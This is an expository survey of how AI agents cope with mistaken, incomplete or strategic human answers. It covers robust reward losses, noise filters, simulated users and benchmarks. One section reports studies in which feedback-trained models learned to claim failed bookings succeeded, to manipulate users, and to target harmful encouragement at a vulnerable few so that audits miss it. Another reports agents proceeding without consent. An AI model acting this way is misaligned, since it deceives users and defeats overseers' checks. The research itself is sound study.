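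Asking a supervisor for approval protects her only if she treats the question as a sign that something may be wrong. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket. Its supervisor can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. At that probability, the robot's planned grasp has an expected value of 49 units to her, so she would approve it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 units and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead, with an expected loss of 840. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, it asks and she stops it.

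An agent that can talk doesn't need this convention, because it can put the warning in the question. For example, it can ask Ana, "The lease has no break clause, and you may change jobs in spring. Shall I sign?" The warning gives her a reason to stop and think, which "Shall I sign?" alone would not.

### Reversible steps and visible assumptions

Sometimes the agent can act in a way that Ana can undo. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant weighs asking against acting, include this in the value of acting:

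$$V_{\text{act}} = \text{value now} + \mathbb{E}[\text{value after a correction}] - \text{cost of correcting}.$$

They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions at higher reasoning effort, so longer reasoning alone doesn't make an agent more careful about asking.

Suppose the agent can reserve the flat for a week, and Ana loses a 1-unit fee if she then withdraws. If visiting the flat doesn't make her judgment more accurate, reserving it is slightly worse than asking her straight away, because of the fee. But if the visit cuts her error rate from 20% to 5%, reserving the flat and following her decision is worth 8.3 units, compared with 7 for signing at once.

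The agent should also tell Ana what it has inferred, such as "I'm assuming that a minute is worth about €8 a month to you, and that you don't need a lift," and make it easy for her to correct. This gives her a chance to mention the feature missing from its model, which more questions about rent and travel time would never uncover. If she doesn't reply, the agent still doesn't have her permission to sign.

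### Asking first and learning from corrections

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks questions before acting and learns from corrections afterwards. The agent keeps written notes on each user. It looks up the relevant notes, asks a question if the request is still ambiguous, and acts. If the user then corrects it, it adds or rewrites a note.

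The two kinds of feedback address different problems. Questions help when the agent knows that it lacks information. They don't help when Ana's preferences have changed and the agent is confidently following an old note, because it sees no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks *T*, even if preferences change only once. Without questions, it grows in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks. With both, the expected number of mistakes is of the order

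$$K + \gamma T m^{-k},$$

where *K* is the number of times preferences change, γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers about each of those. Suppose Ana's preferences change twice in 100 tasks, 30 of them are ambiguous, and the agent asks two three-way questions about each. The formula gives 2 + 30/9, or about five mistakes.

The researchers tested the agent on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The agent first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and tested it a second time. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version got right.

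| Version | Household, original preferences | Household, changed | Shopping, original | Shopping, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, though it prevented many mistakes early in learning. Preventing those mistakes matters more when the agent is choosing Ana's flat than when it is choosing her drink, because she can't reasonably spend a year in the wrong flat just to correct it. With questions alone, the agent did worse on household tasks after the change than an agent with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes and rarely asked.

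The theorem assumes that users answer truthfully and without error, and that each correction reveals the right action. If Ana answered 10% of clarifying questions wrongly and the agent followed a single answer each time, it would make about three mistakes in 30 ambiguous tasks, however well it chose its questions. A mistaken correction could do more harm, since the agent would overwrite a correct note and keep acting on the wrong one until she noticed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and suggest that future agents detect conflicts and ask about them. When a correction contradicts a note, for example, Ana's agent could keep the old note and ask whether her preference has changed or this was an exception.

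## Training for robustness to bad answers

Developers train most agents before real users interact with them, using stored answers from many people or practice conversations with simulated users, which are usually language models. When a stored answer looks wrong, the developer can only decide how much to trust it. In a conversation, the agent can ask again, but it can also influence what the person says next.

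### Penalties that allow for flipped answers

A reward model learns from stored comparisons by paying a penalty for each one. If *m* is the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one, the standard penalty is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here σ(*m*) is the probability of the answer under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

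Suppose one of Ana's stored answers prefers the far flat, but her other answers suggest that the near flat is worth €150 a month more to her. With €50 as one unit, *m* is −3 and the penalty is 3.05. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider what happens if some accident reverses each stored answer with probability ε. The penalty that follows from this assumption is

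$$L_\varepsilon = -\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

At ε = 20%, the penalty for Ana's odd answer falls from 3.05 to 1.48. The penalty's slope matters more, because it determines how much the answer changes the scores.

| Margin *m* | Standard penalty | Penalty with ε = 20% | Standard push | Push with ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (the model agrees) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
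| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Under the standard penalty, the answers that fit the model worst influence its training most. With the correction, an answer that mildly contradicts the model still has an effect, but one that strongly contradicts it has almost none. The formula is the same as the earlier one for mis-taps, with λ = 2ε.

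The σ in the formula already allows for errors on close calls, so ε should cover only the errors that remain when the choice is easy. A developer who set ε to the 14.6% implied by repeated conjoint questions would probably count many close-call errors twice. It would be better to estimate ε from contradictions on repeated easy questions.

Chowdhury and colleagues prefer a different correction. They object that the average of $L_\varepsilon$ over flipped and unflipped answers differs from the standard penalty on clean answers, and propose

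$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This method raises the penalty for Ana's odd answer to 4.05 and turns the penalty for an answer that agrees with the model into a bonus of 0.95. If her true preference has a margin of +3 and one stored answer in five is wrong, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, exactly what clean answers would give. The method corrects the total without identifying which answers are wrong. However, the bonus keeps growing with the margin, so a very flexible model trained on one answer per pair could push its scores to extremes.

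Chowdhury and colleagues tested this loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they flipped many labels on purpose, ordinary DPO got much worse, while their version held up and also beat a common alternative that softens every label. They prove that the trained system's shortfall in reward is at most of the order

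$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

for *d* adjustable parameters and *n* comparisons. To keep the same guarantee at a flip rate of 20%, a developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as with clean labels, and at 40% needs 25 times as many.

The proof assumes that every answer has the same known chance of being flipped. In practice, the researchers choose ε by trying several values on held-out data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead uses a neural network to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. This fits human answers better, but the network can also assign a high flip probability to a sincere but unusual preference, so the problem of separating preferences from errors remains.

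### Filtering out suspect answers

Instead of discounting suspect answers, a program can remove them. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, do this for simulated robots that learn from comparisons between short clips of movement. Their method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. Early in training, a wrong answer should therefore stand out by its large penalty. RIME works in four steps:

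1. Before anyone answers a question, the robot explores, and the reward model learns to predict how novel each situation is. This "warm start" gives it something better than random scores to begin with.
2. At each update, the program calculates the standard penalty for every stored answer and keeps the answers below a moving threshold.
3. It reverses any answer with a penalty above 6.9, which means that the model gave that answer less than one chance in 1,000.
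4. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed answers and leaves out the rest.

The threshold comes from a short argument. If the model's penalty on every correct answer is at most ρ, it gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its penalty is at least about

$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With ρ = 0.1, correct answers have a loss of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35. Because the robot keeps producing new kinds of movement that the model has not yet been trained on, RIME adds a margin of tolerance, which shrinks during training.

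Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with a program that answered correctly except for random flips, at five error rates up to 30%. Averaged across these rates, robots successfully pressed a button 86% of the time with RIME and 50% with PEBBLE, the same learning method without the filter. On a running task, the filter made no difference. RIME also still needed more data when more answers were wrong. With 10,000 comparisons, the success rate for pressing the button fell from 99.9% at a 10% error rate to 39% at 30%, and doubling the comparisons raised it to 80%.

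Five students with no background in robotics also gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a scoring formula written by experts. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is encouraging, but some of the disagreement may have reflected different views of what makes a good backflip rather than mistakes.

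### Errors that follow the features of the options

RIME's argument requires the model to be confident about every correct answer. If the model rates two options as equally good, either answer gets a penalty of 0.69, so the filter can't separate right answers from wrong ones. People make many of their mistakes on these pairs.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on such errors. Some of the simulated teachers made more errors when two clips looked alike, some when the robot's joints applied very different amounts of force, and some on pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. Others combined these tendencies. Another made errors selected to get past RIME's filter.

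At an error rate of 10%, these errors did more harm than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. For the other three error rates tested, the paper's final scores give 11 of 24 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs in each setting. Errors on uncertain pairs did the clearest harm. On the running task at a 30% error rate, they cut RIME's average score to 182, compared with 473 for random errors.

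Errors that always accompany the same feature are also hard to filter because they agree with the answers to similar pairs, whereas a random flip contradicts them. If Ana underrates every flat with a yearly price, the reward model learns that yearly prices are bad, and when she does rate such a flat accurately, that answer looks like the error.

The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. On the running task, at least one of these beat RIME in 94% of the settings, which suggests that the filter was often removing useful answers. On the two walking tasks, this happened in 63% and 56% of the settings, less often than the 75% expected if all four methods were equally good.

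Some errors tied to features were fairly harmless. A small vision-language model judged which of two pictures showed a better-balanced pole, and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. A robot trained on its answers still learned far better than one trained on answers with random errors at the same rate. The vision-language model mostly confused pictures that were nearly identical, and such mistakes distort the reward model little.

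### How a reward model hides the damage

In experiments separate from the choice-swapping study, Wu measured how flipped labels affect reward models for language. Wu trained each model on 160,800 comparisons of AI replies, with up to half of the labels reversed at random, then tested it on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The *reward signal* in these tests is the average difference in score between the chosen and the rejected reply. It halved in a model with 86 million parameters when 16% of labels were wrong, and in one with 2 billion when 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply scores higher, fell little at first, by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong.

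A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time. If noise then flips 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The margin that fits these labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still wins. Even an ideal learner would lose almost half of its margin without losing any accuracy. As with a wrong β, this does little harm if every margin shrinks by the same proportion.

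The rankings in Wu's experiment did change, however. Flipping 10% of the labels reversed the small model's ranking of 11% of test pairs, and flipping 30% reversed its ranking of 20%. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

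Wu tested whether this affects what users receive by having each reward model choose the best of up to 64 replies to the same prompt, then scoring the choice with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the choice improved on a random pick, and when half were wrong it was no better than random. The models trained on wrong labels still gave their own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress.

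Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, which almost destroyed the reward signal and reversed 40% of the small model's verdicts. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of the signal intact and reversed 23% of verdicts, about as many as random flips at the same rate.

This seems to conflict with the balancing-pole result, where confusions were harmless, probably because Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which teaches a model the opposite of each fine distinction. Someone who can't tell two options apart is wrong only about half the time. If people guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels would be wrong, and the model would learn nothing from those pairs. Real annotators probably fall between these cases, because a shared habit such as favouring the longer reply can push many close calls the same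 way.

### Practice with missing answers

An agent can follow up on a bad answer in conversation, and one way to train it to do so is to give it bad answers to practise on. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Not Every User Says It All*, with agents that handle shop orders or book restaurants, hotels and trains. A language model played the customer, and the researchers replaced each sentence of its replies, with a probability of 20% or 40%, with a marker meaning "inaudible". They always left the opening request intact. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the customer didn't know which parts the agent had missed.

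The table gives the share of booking tasks that the larger of two agents completed. The "grouped" method is Bao and colleagues' own.

| Training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Standard, complete replies | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Standard, 40% masked | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Grouped, complete replies | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| Grouped, 40% masked | 87.1% | 81.5% |

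Including masked replies in standard training did not clearly improve how well the agent handled them. Mixing masked and complete conversations, or masking more as training went on, gained at most about three points over training on complete replies. Three runs of a single set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points, so gains of this size could be chance. On the shop orders, the larger agent did slightly worse with masked replies after training on them.

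Nor did it help to ask more. A prompt warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by less than two points in either direction. To find out why, Bao and colleagues copied 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the customer to repeat it once recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%. (A later check found that some of the 150 had lost no required booking detail. In the 105 correctly chosen cases, asking once recovered 25%.)

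The agents were also bad at recognising which details were missing. In a separate test, they listed 62% to 65% of the missing booking details as missing, but also 53% to 58% of the details they had already received. Telling an agent which fields were missing produced only 14% of the improvement from restoring the reply.

### Giving credit to the right question

Standard training helped little, partly because of how it assigns credit. Bao and colleagues used GRPO, which runs each task several times and rewards every turn in a run according to whether that run did better than average. If the agent asks a good question and then wastes ten turns on a failed search, the question and the search get the same credit.

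In their grouped method, the agent writes a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to get the missing information. The training program finds turns in different runs where the notes describe the same situation, and compares how those runs ended. In one example, the agent in three runs knows the area, the type of food and the number of guests, but not the day. In two of the runs, it asks for the day and then books a table. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. Under GRPO, the premature booking gets a credit of −1, like every other turn in that run. The comparison lowers it to −2.09, so the agent learns which action caused the failure.

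The notes don't help by themselves. With masked replies, a smaller agent that wrote the same notes completed 60% of booking tasks under standard training and 77% under the grouped method. The notes can be wrong, as long as the agent describes similar situations in the same way.

The method also improved results when replies were complete, so it seems to be a better way to train conversational agents in general rather than a specific defence against missing information. The larger agent performed almost the same whether grouped training used complete or masked replies. Gains on shop orders were less consistent, and the larger agent beat its closest rival there by only one point.

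Masking only tests the agent on missing answers, not false ones. The marker even shows the agent where something is missing, but Ana would give no such clue if she forgot to mention her bad knee. If she gives her false limit of €950, nothing appears to be missing. The agent's note lists her budget as known, and the grouping ignores the values of known details, so it treats runs with the false limit the same as runs with the true one. Bao and colleagues say that mistaken and inconsistent users still need study.

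Training on complete replies also made the agent more likely to proceed without seeing a customer's consent, which matters for a lease. When masking hid the customer's "yes", the untrained agent went ahead 18% of the time and the trained agent 78%. The reward depended only on whether the final order was right, so the agent learned that it didn't need to wait for consent.

### Simulated users as training partners

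A simulated user can also mislead an agent by being too easy to work with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person with a certain goal. Another was the same model after further training on messages people had sent to chatbots.

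The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing partner to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the partner fitted to human messages 58% of the time over the untrained assistant and 57% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing partner.

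People who use chatbots rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, while models that role-play users tend to be cooperative and clear. An assistant trained with a role-playing model scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that model, and another assistant scored 88.7. When tested with a model fitted to human messages, the first scored 73 and the second 82.5. Testing only with the role-playing model would have missed this difference.

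Making the role-playing partners more realistic, for example by telling some to be impatient, closed part of the gap on an automated benchmark. Using a larger model to play the role didn't clearly help, but using a larger model trained on human messages produced a better assistant.

The study supports fitting simulated users to real messages, but a 58% win rate is a modest gain, and the task was writing a blog post, which differs from finding out what someone wants. None of the users had a hidden limit that the assistant had to discover, and no simulated user lied on purpose.

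A simulated user that answers badly by accident can spoil training in another way. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward an agent for each useful question. They measure usefulness by how much the user's reply raises the probability that an unchanging copy of the model gives to the correct final answer:

$$\text{reward} \propto \ln \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with the reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without the reply})}.$$

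Suppose a simulated user asks for a company's losses without naming the year, and the agent asks which year they mean. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 40% to 80%, the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is +0.69. If the user wrongly says "2018" and the probability falls from 40% to 10%, the logarithm is −1.39, which the program limits to −0.5. Training then discourages the agent from asking the question, even though it was a good one.

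The researchers replaced their main simulated user, GPT-4o, with smaller models and kept the other settings the same. The score for answer quality after a question was 0.768 with GPT-4o, 0.752 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.536 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In eight cases they checked by hand, the 7-billion model's replies matched the user's intention in all eight, and the 3-billion model's in only one.

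Wrong replies during the test could explain part of the lower score. But with the weakest partner, the agent also asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% with GPT-4o, so it had probably learned that asking seldom helps. An agent learns a response model from its training partner, even if no one specifies one. If the partner answers worse than real people do, the agent learns to ask too little.

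### When the agent learns to influence the answers

An agent can also earn good ratings by fooling the person, as Laidlaw and colleagues warned. Suppose it tries to book a viewing for Ana and fails. She gives it a thumbs-up 30% of the time if it admits this, and 90% of the time if it claims to have booked the viewing. She won't find out that the claim is false until she arrives, so training on her ratings teaches the agent to lie.

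Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the ticket-booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as using drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model gave responsible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to give in.

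Even when only 2% of the simulated users in these therapy-like conversations gave ratings that rewarded harmful responses, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Everyone else got appropriate advice, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

Williams and colleagues' remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the model's results on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

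The researchers simulated these users and made them easy to exploit. The background descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to pick out than real people might be. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. According to Wu, Shapira and colleagues (2026) later found that such training can amplify flattery when labellers share a bias.

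Agents can also change what people say without deceiving them. In Bao and colleagues' shop conversations, an agent trained on heavily masked replies got customers to say 28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 for an agent trained on complete replies, without using more turns. Getting extra sentences is a sensible safeguard when some may be lost, but they require more effort from customers, which the reward didn't include.

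Filters and corrected penalties don't protect against an agent that manipulates ratings. Ana's thumbs-up for the false booking is sincere, and she would give it again if asked, so it looks like a reliable answer. The reward has to depend on something the agent can't change by talking to her, such as whether the booking exists.

### A training recipe

The steps below combine these findings. "Tested" means someone has tried the step and measured the result, and "conjectured" means the step follows from the evidence but none of the studies described here tried it.

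| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat some easy comparisons, and use the contradictions to set the flip rate ε | Conjectured. Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by trial on held-out data |
| 2. Train the reward model with a penalty that allows for flips | Tested with random flips added on purpose |
| 3. Put very surprising answers to the person again in another form, instead of deleting or reversing them | Conjectured. RIME's automatic deletion and reversal is tested, and does worse when errors follow the features of the options |
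| 4. Check which replies the reward model picks, as well as its accuracy | Tested as a way to reveal damage, but it needs a trusted set of labels for comparison |
| 5. Practise with simulated users fitted to real people's messages | Tested with people, on writing tasks only |
| 6. Give credit by comparing turns taken in the same situation | Tested with simulated customers and missing replies |
| 7. Let simulated users give wrong, careless and self-interested answers | Conjectured |
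| 8. Reward the agent for meeting the simulated user's hidden goal, not for the user's approval | Tested by Laidlaw and colleagues in Minecraft, but not with users who give false answers |

Step 7 is the most direct preparation for bad answers and has the least evidence behind it. The masking results are a reason for caution, because exposure to incomplete replies taught the agents almost nothing. Step 7 would probably need step 8 to work. Suppose a simulated Ana gives her false limit of €950. If the agent is rewarded for her approval, it can search below €950 and please her. If it is rewarded for how well the flat suits her, training can teach it that explaining how it uses her limit, or asking about one good flat at €1,000, sometimes leads to a better result. The false answers would also have to be about as common as they are among real users. If they were much more common, the agent might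 learn to stop asking, as happened with the weakest partner in Li, Wu and Meng's test.

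## Testing whether an agent copes with bad answers

To score an agent, a tester has to know which choice was right for the person. Nobody knows this for certain about a real person, so most tests start with a simulated person whose preferences the tester can set.

### A test procedure

1. Fix a utility function. The tester decides, for example, that a minute is worth €8 a month to a simulated Ana, and calculates her answers from that figure.
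2. Run the agent with clean answers, to see how well it does when nothing goes wrong.
3. Add one fault at a time, at several strengths. The simulated Ana might slip on 5%, 15% or 30% of questions, grow more careless with each question, value a minute less whenever a price is yearly, or give a false limit of €950.
4. Combine the faults, because a real person can be tired and confused at once.
5. Repeat the most revealing conditions with real people.

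The tester should repeat steps 1 to 4 with many different utility functions. Otherwise an agent that always picks the near flat could look perfect. The agent shouldn't know which fault it is facing, since it won't know this about a real user either.

### What to measure

*Regret* is the most useful single measure because it gives serious mistakes more weight than trivial ones. *Success lost* is how much the agent's share of right choices falls when the tester replaces the clean respondent with a faulty one.

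To check *calibration*, the tester collects all the cases in which the agent was about 90% sure and sees whether it was right in about 90% of them. The agent that assumed a 10% error rate when Ana's was 40% would fail this check. It may still pick the right flat quite often, so a test of its choices alone could miss the problem.

The *number of questions* matters because an agent can become more robust by asking every question three times. The tester can give every agent the same question limit or subtract points for each question asked.

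The last measure is how often the agent acts after the person explicitly refuses. The tester knows what the simulated person wants, and can therefore separate overrides that corrected a mistake from those that went against a real wish. In the lease example, the agent that underestimated Ana overrode all her refusals, although 68% of them were right.

The figures in the next table are invented. Three agents choose between the near and far flats for many simulated renters, and each wrong choice costs the renter €50 a month.

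| Agent | Right choice, clean answers | Right choice, faulty answers | Points lost | Regret a month, faulty answers | Questions | Refusals overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 82% | 12 | €9 | 6 | 3% |
| B | 65% | 62% | 3 | €19 | 2 | 40% |
| C | 93% | 70% | 23 | €15 | 3 | 0% |

Agent A is the best of the three, although B loses the fewest points when answers are faulty. Even with faulty answers, A is right more often than B is with clean ones. B guesses mainly from what other renters want, so bad answers hardly affect it, and an agent that ignored Ana completely would lose nothing. Dividing the success rate with faulty answers by the rate with clean ones also favors B, which keeps 95% of its success while A keeps only 87%. A tester should therefore always report the success rate with clean answers next to the loss. A asks four more questions than B, but it saves the renter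 €120 over a twelve-month lease.

### Scripted teachers

Robotics researchers had long tested preference learning with a program that always gave the right answer. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced it with five flawed "teachers". Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot's movement, and each has a single fault. The teachers come from one formula. If *r* is the known reward at each of the *H* moments in a clip, the clip's value to the teacher is

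$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t,$$

and the teacher chooses between two clips by the Boltzmann model, with *R* in place of utility.

| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Random | β = 1, so close calls often go wrong |
| Mistaken | Finds the better clip, then gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so later moments count for more |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are worth less than a threshold |
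| Indifferent | Says "equal" if the clips' values differ by less than a threshold |

Every teacher except the random one has a β so large that it adds no randomness to their answers. γ is 1 for every teacher except the short-sighted one, for whom the first moment of a 25-moment clip counts 8% as much as the last. The two thresholds are 10% of what the robot currently earns in a clip of that length, so these teachers become more demanding as the robot improves.

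The robots had to walk on two legs or four, press a button, or sweep an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues scored each robot on the walking tasks by dividing its reward by the reward of a robot trained directly on the true reward. For the button and sweeping tasks, they used the success rate.

Wrong answers did the most harm, and both learning methods often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers. The skipping and indifferent teachers did much less harm. On the four-legged task, robots learned more from them than from the perfect teacher, probably because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when the difference is trivial. A standard remedy for wrong labels, which treats every answer as slightly uncertain, helped only a little.

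These teachers never tire, and they say "equal" only when it is nearly true. Ana might say it to avoid thinking about the question.

Real teachers also judge differently from scripted ones. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled clips themselves and often disagreed with a script based on the task's official reward. In a maze, a person could see that the robot was facing the right way, which the script did not measure. Two existing kinds of reward model did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on some tasks. Across four maze tasks with human labels, agents trained with a standard reward model scored 20 on average, compared with 49 for the researchers' new model and 59 for the official reward. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

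### Conversations with simulated users

Testing an agent that talks to people requires a user who can reply, so newer tests usually have a language model play the user. A simulated user can make a task harder without saying anything false. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose their temper, or send messages that are very short or break off midway.

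The agents made bookings in 89 scenarios from the MultiWOZ benchmark and handled airline and shop requests in 157 scenarios from τ-bench. A run succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. The researchers repeated any conversation in which the customer had left out something essential, so missing information can't explain the failures.

Customers who wandered off the subject did the most harm, cutting success by an average of 29% relative to cooperative customers. Agents also ended these conversations without booking anything more often. Impatient customers made every model apologise much more, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task.

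A model can lose little when customers become impatient and still perform badly. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano succeeded 23.6% of the time with cooperative customers and 26.7% with impatient ones, which makes it the most robust of the five models by relative success. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 92.7% to 90.7%, so it ranks lower on this measure even though it succeeded far more often.

Combined faults can lower an agent's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.4 percentage points when customers wandered, 4.5 when they sent incomplete messages, and 16.6 when they did both. In five of the six possible pairs of faults, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the two separate losses.

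The quality of the simulation also matters. When the researchers merely instructed a language model to wander and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini lost only about 6 points. Nine human judges rated the fuller simulation more realistic about 70% of the time.

Shim and colleagues' customers know what they want from the start. *ACCORD* (2026) tests preferences that change or appear during a conversation, with 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference:

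- Some are firm, but the user mentions them only when asked.
- Some are flexible, and the agent gets partial credit if it can't meet them.
- Some are impossible, so the agent has to say so and find out the user's second choice.
- Some are *triggered*, meaning that they appear only when the agent mentions a feature. For example, a runner may not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist until the agent shows her a pair.

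Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, satisfied every preference in 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel scenarios. In the shopping tasks it completed, it met 80% of the firm preferences but only 23% of the triggered ones. In travel, it scored lowest on impossible preferences, at 61%.

The agents also sent users few messages. In at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 bought something without sending the user any messages. A prompt that made agents decide at every step whether to consult the user did not consistently help. With this prompt, the weakest model asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7% without it.

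Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested in *AppWorld-UL* whether agents notice that they need to ask the user something. They took tasks in nine simulated everyday apps and removed a detail, made the request impossible, or added a reason to get the user's approval. Some of the 516 tasks combine two or three of these changes. The simulated user can answer only a fixed list of questions and tells the agent to decide everything else itself. An agent passes only if it completes the task and asks every question on the list.

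The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of the tasks, and one using GPT-5.5 passed 41.8%. When the researchers gave the GPT-5.5 agent all the answers at the start, it passed 78.1%. When the user refused to reveal anything, it passed 12.8%. On the tasks they failed, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

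The approval tasks come closest to testing whether an agent accepts a refusal. In one type, the user wants the agent to check before buying something if the price has gone up. The Claude agent passed 61% of the approval tasks, but the failures include ordinary mistakes as well as skipped approvals, so the scores don't show how often an agent went ahead after the user said no.

The table compares how the tests cover the four faults described at the start.

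| Test | Slips | Low effort and fatigue | Wording and context | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly, through teachers who overrate the end of a clip | No |
| Shim and colleagues | Partly, through messages sent too early | Partly, through very short messages | No | No |
| *ACCORD* | No | No | Partly, through preferences that depend on what the agent mentions | No |
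| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

None of the four tests includes strategic answers or measures calibration. In the three conversational tests, the user never gives a false answer about what they want. *ACCORD* checks each of the user's replies against the user's instructions and regenerates it if they conflict, which removes the mistakes an agent would meet in practice.

To answer strategically, the simulated Ana needs a true limit, a belief about what the agent does with limits, and a rule for choosing the answer that serves her best given that belief. Having her always say €950 would only add another fixed error. If the agent convinces her that it won't spend up to her limit, she should tell the truth. The test could record how often the agent gets her to tell the truth, along with her regret.

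### Testing the simulated users

A simulated user can itself be faulty. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only instructions for generating them, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

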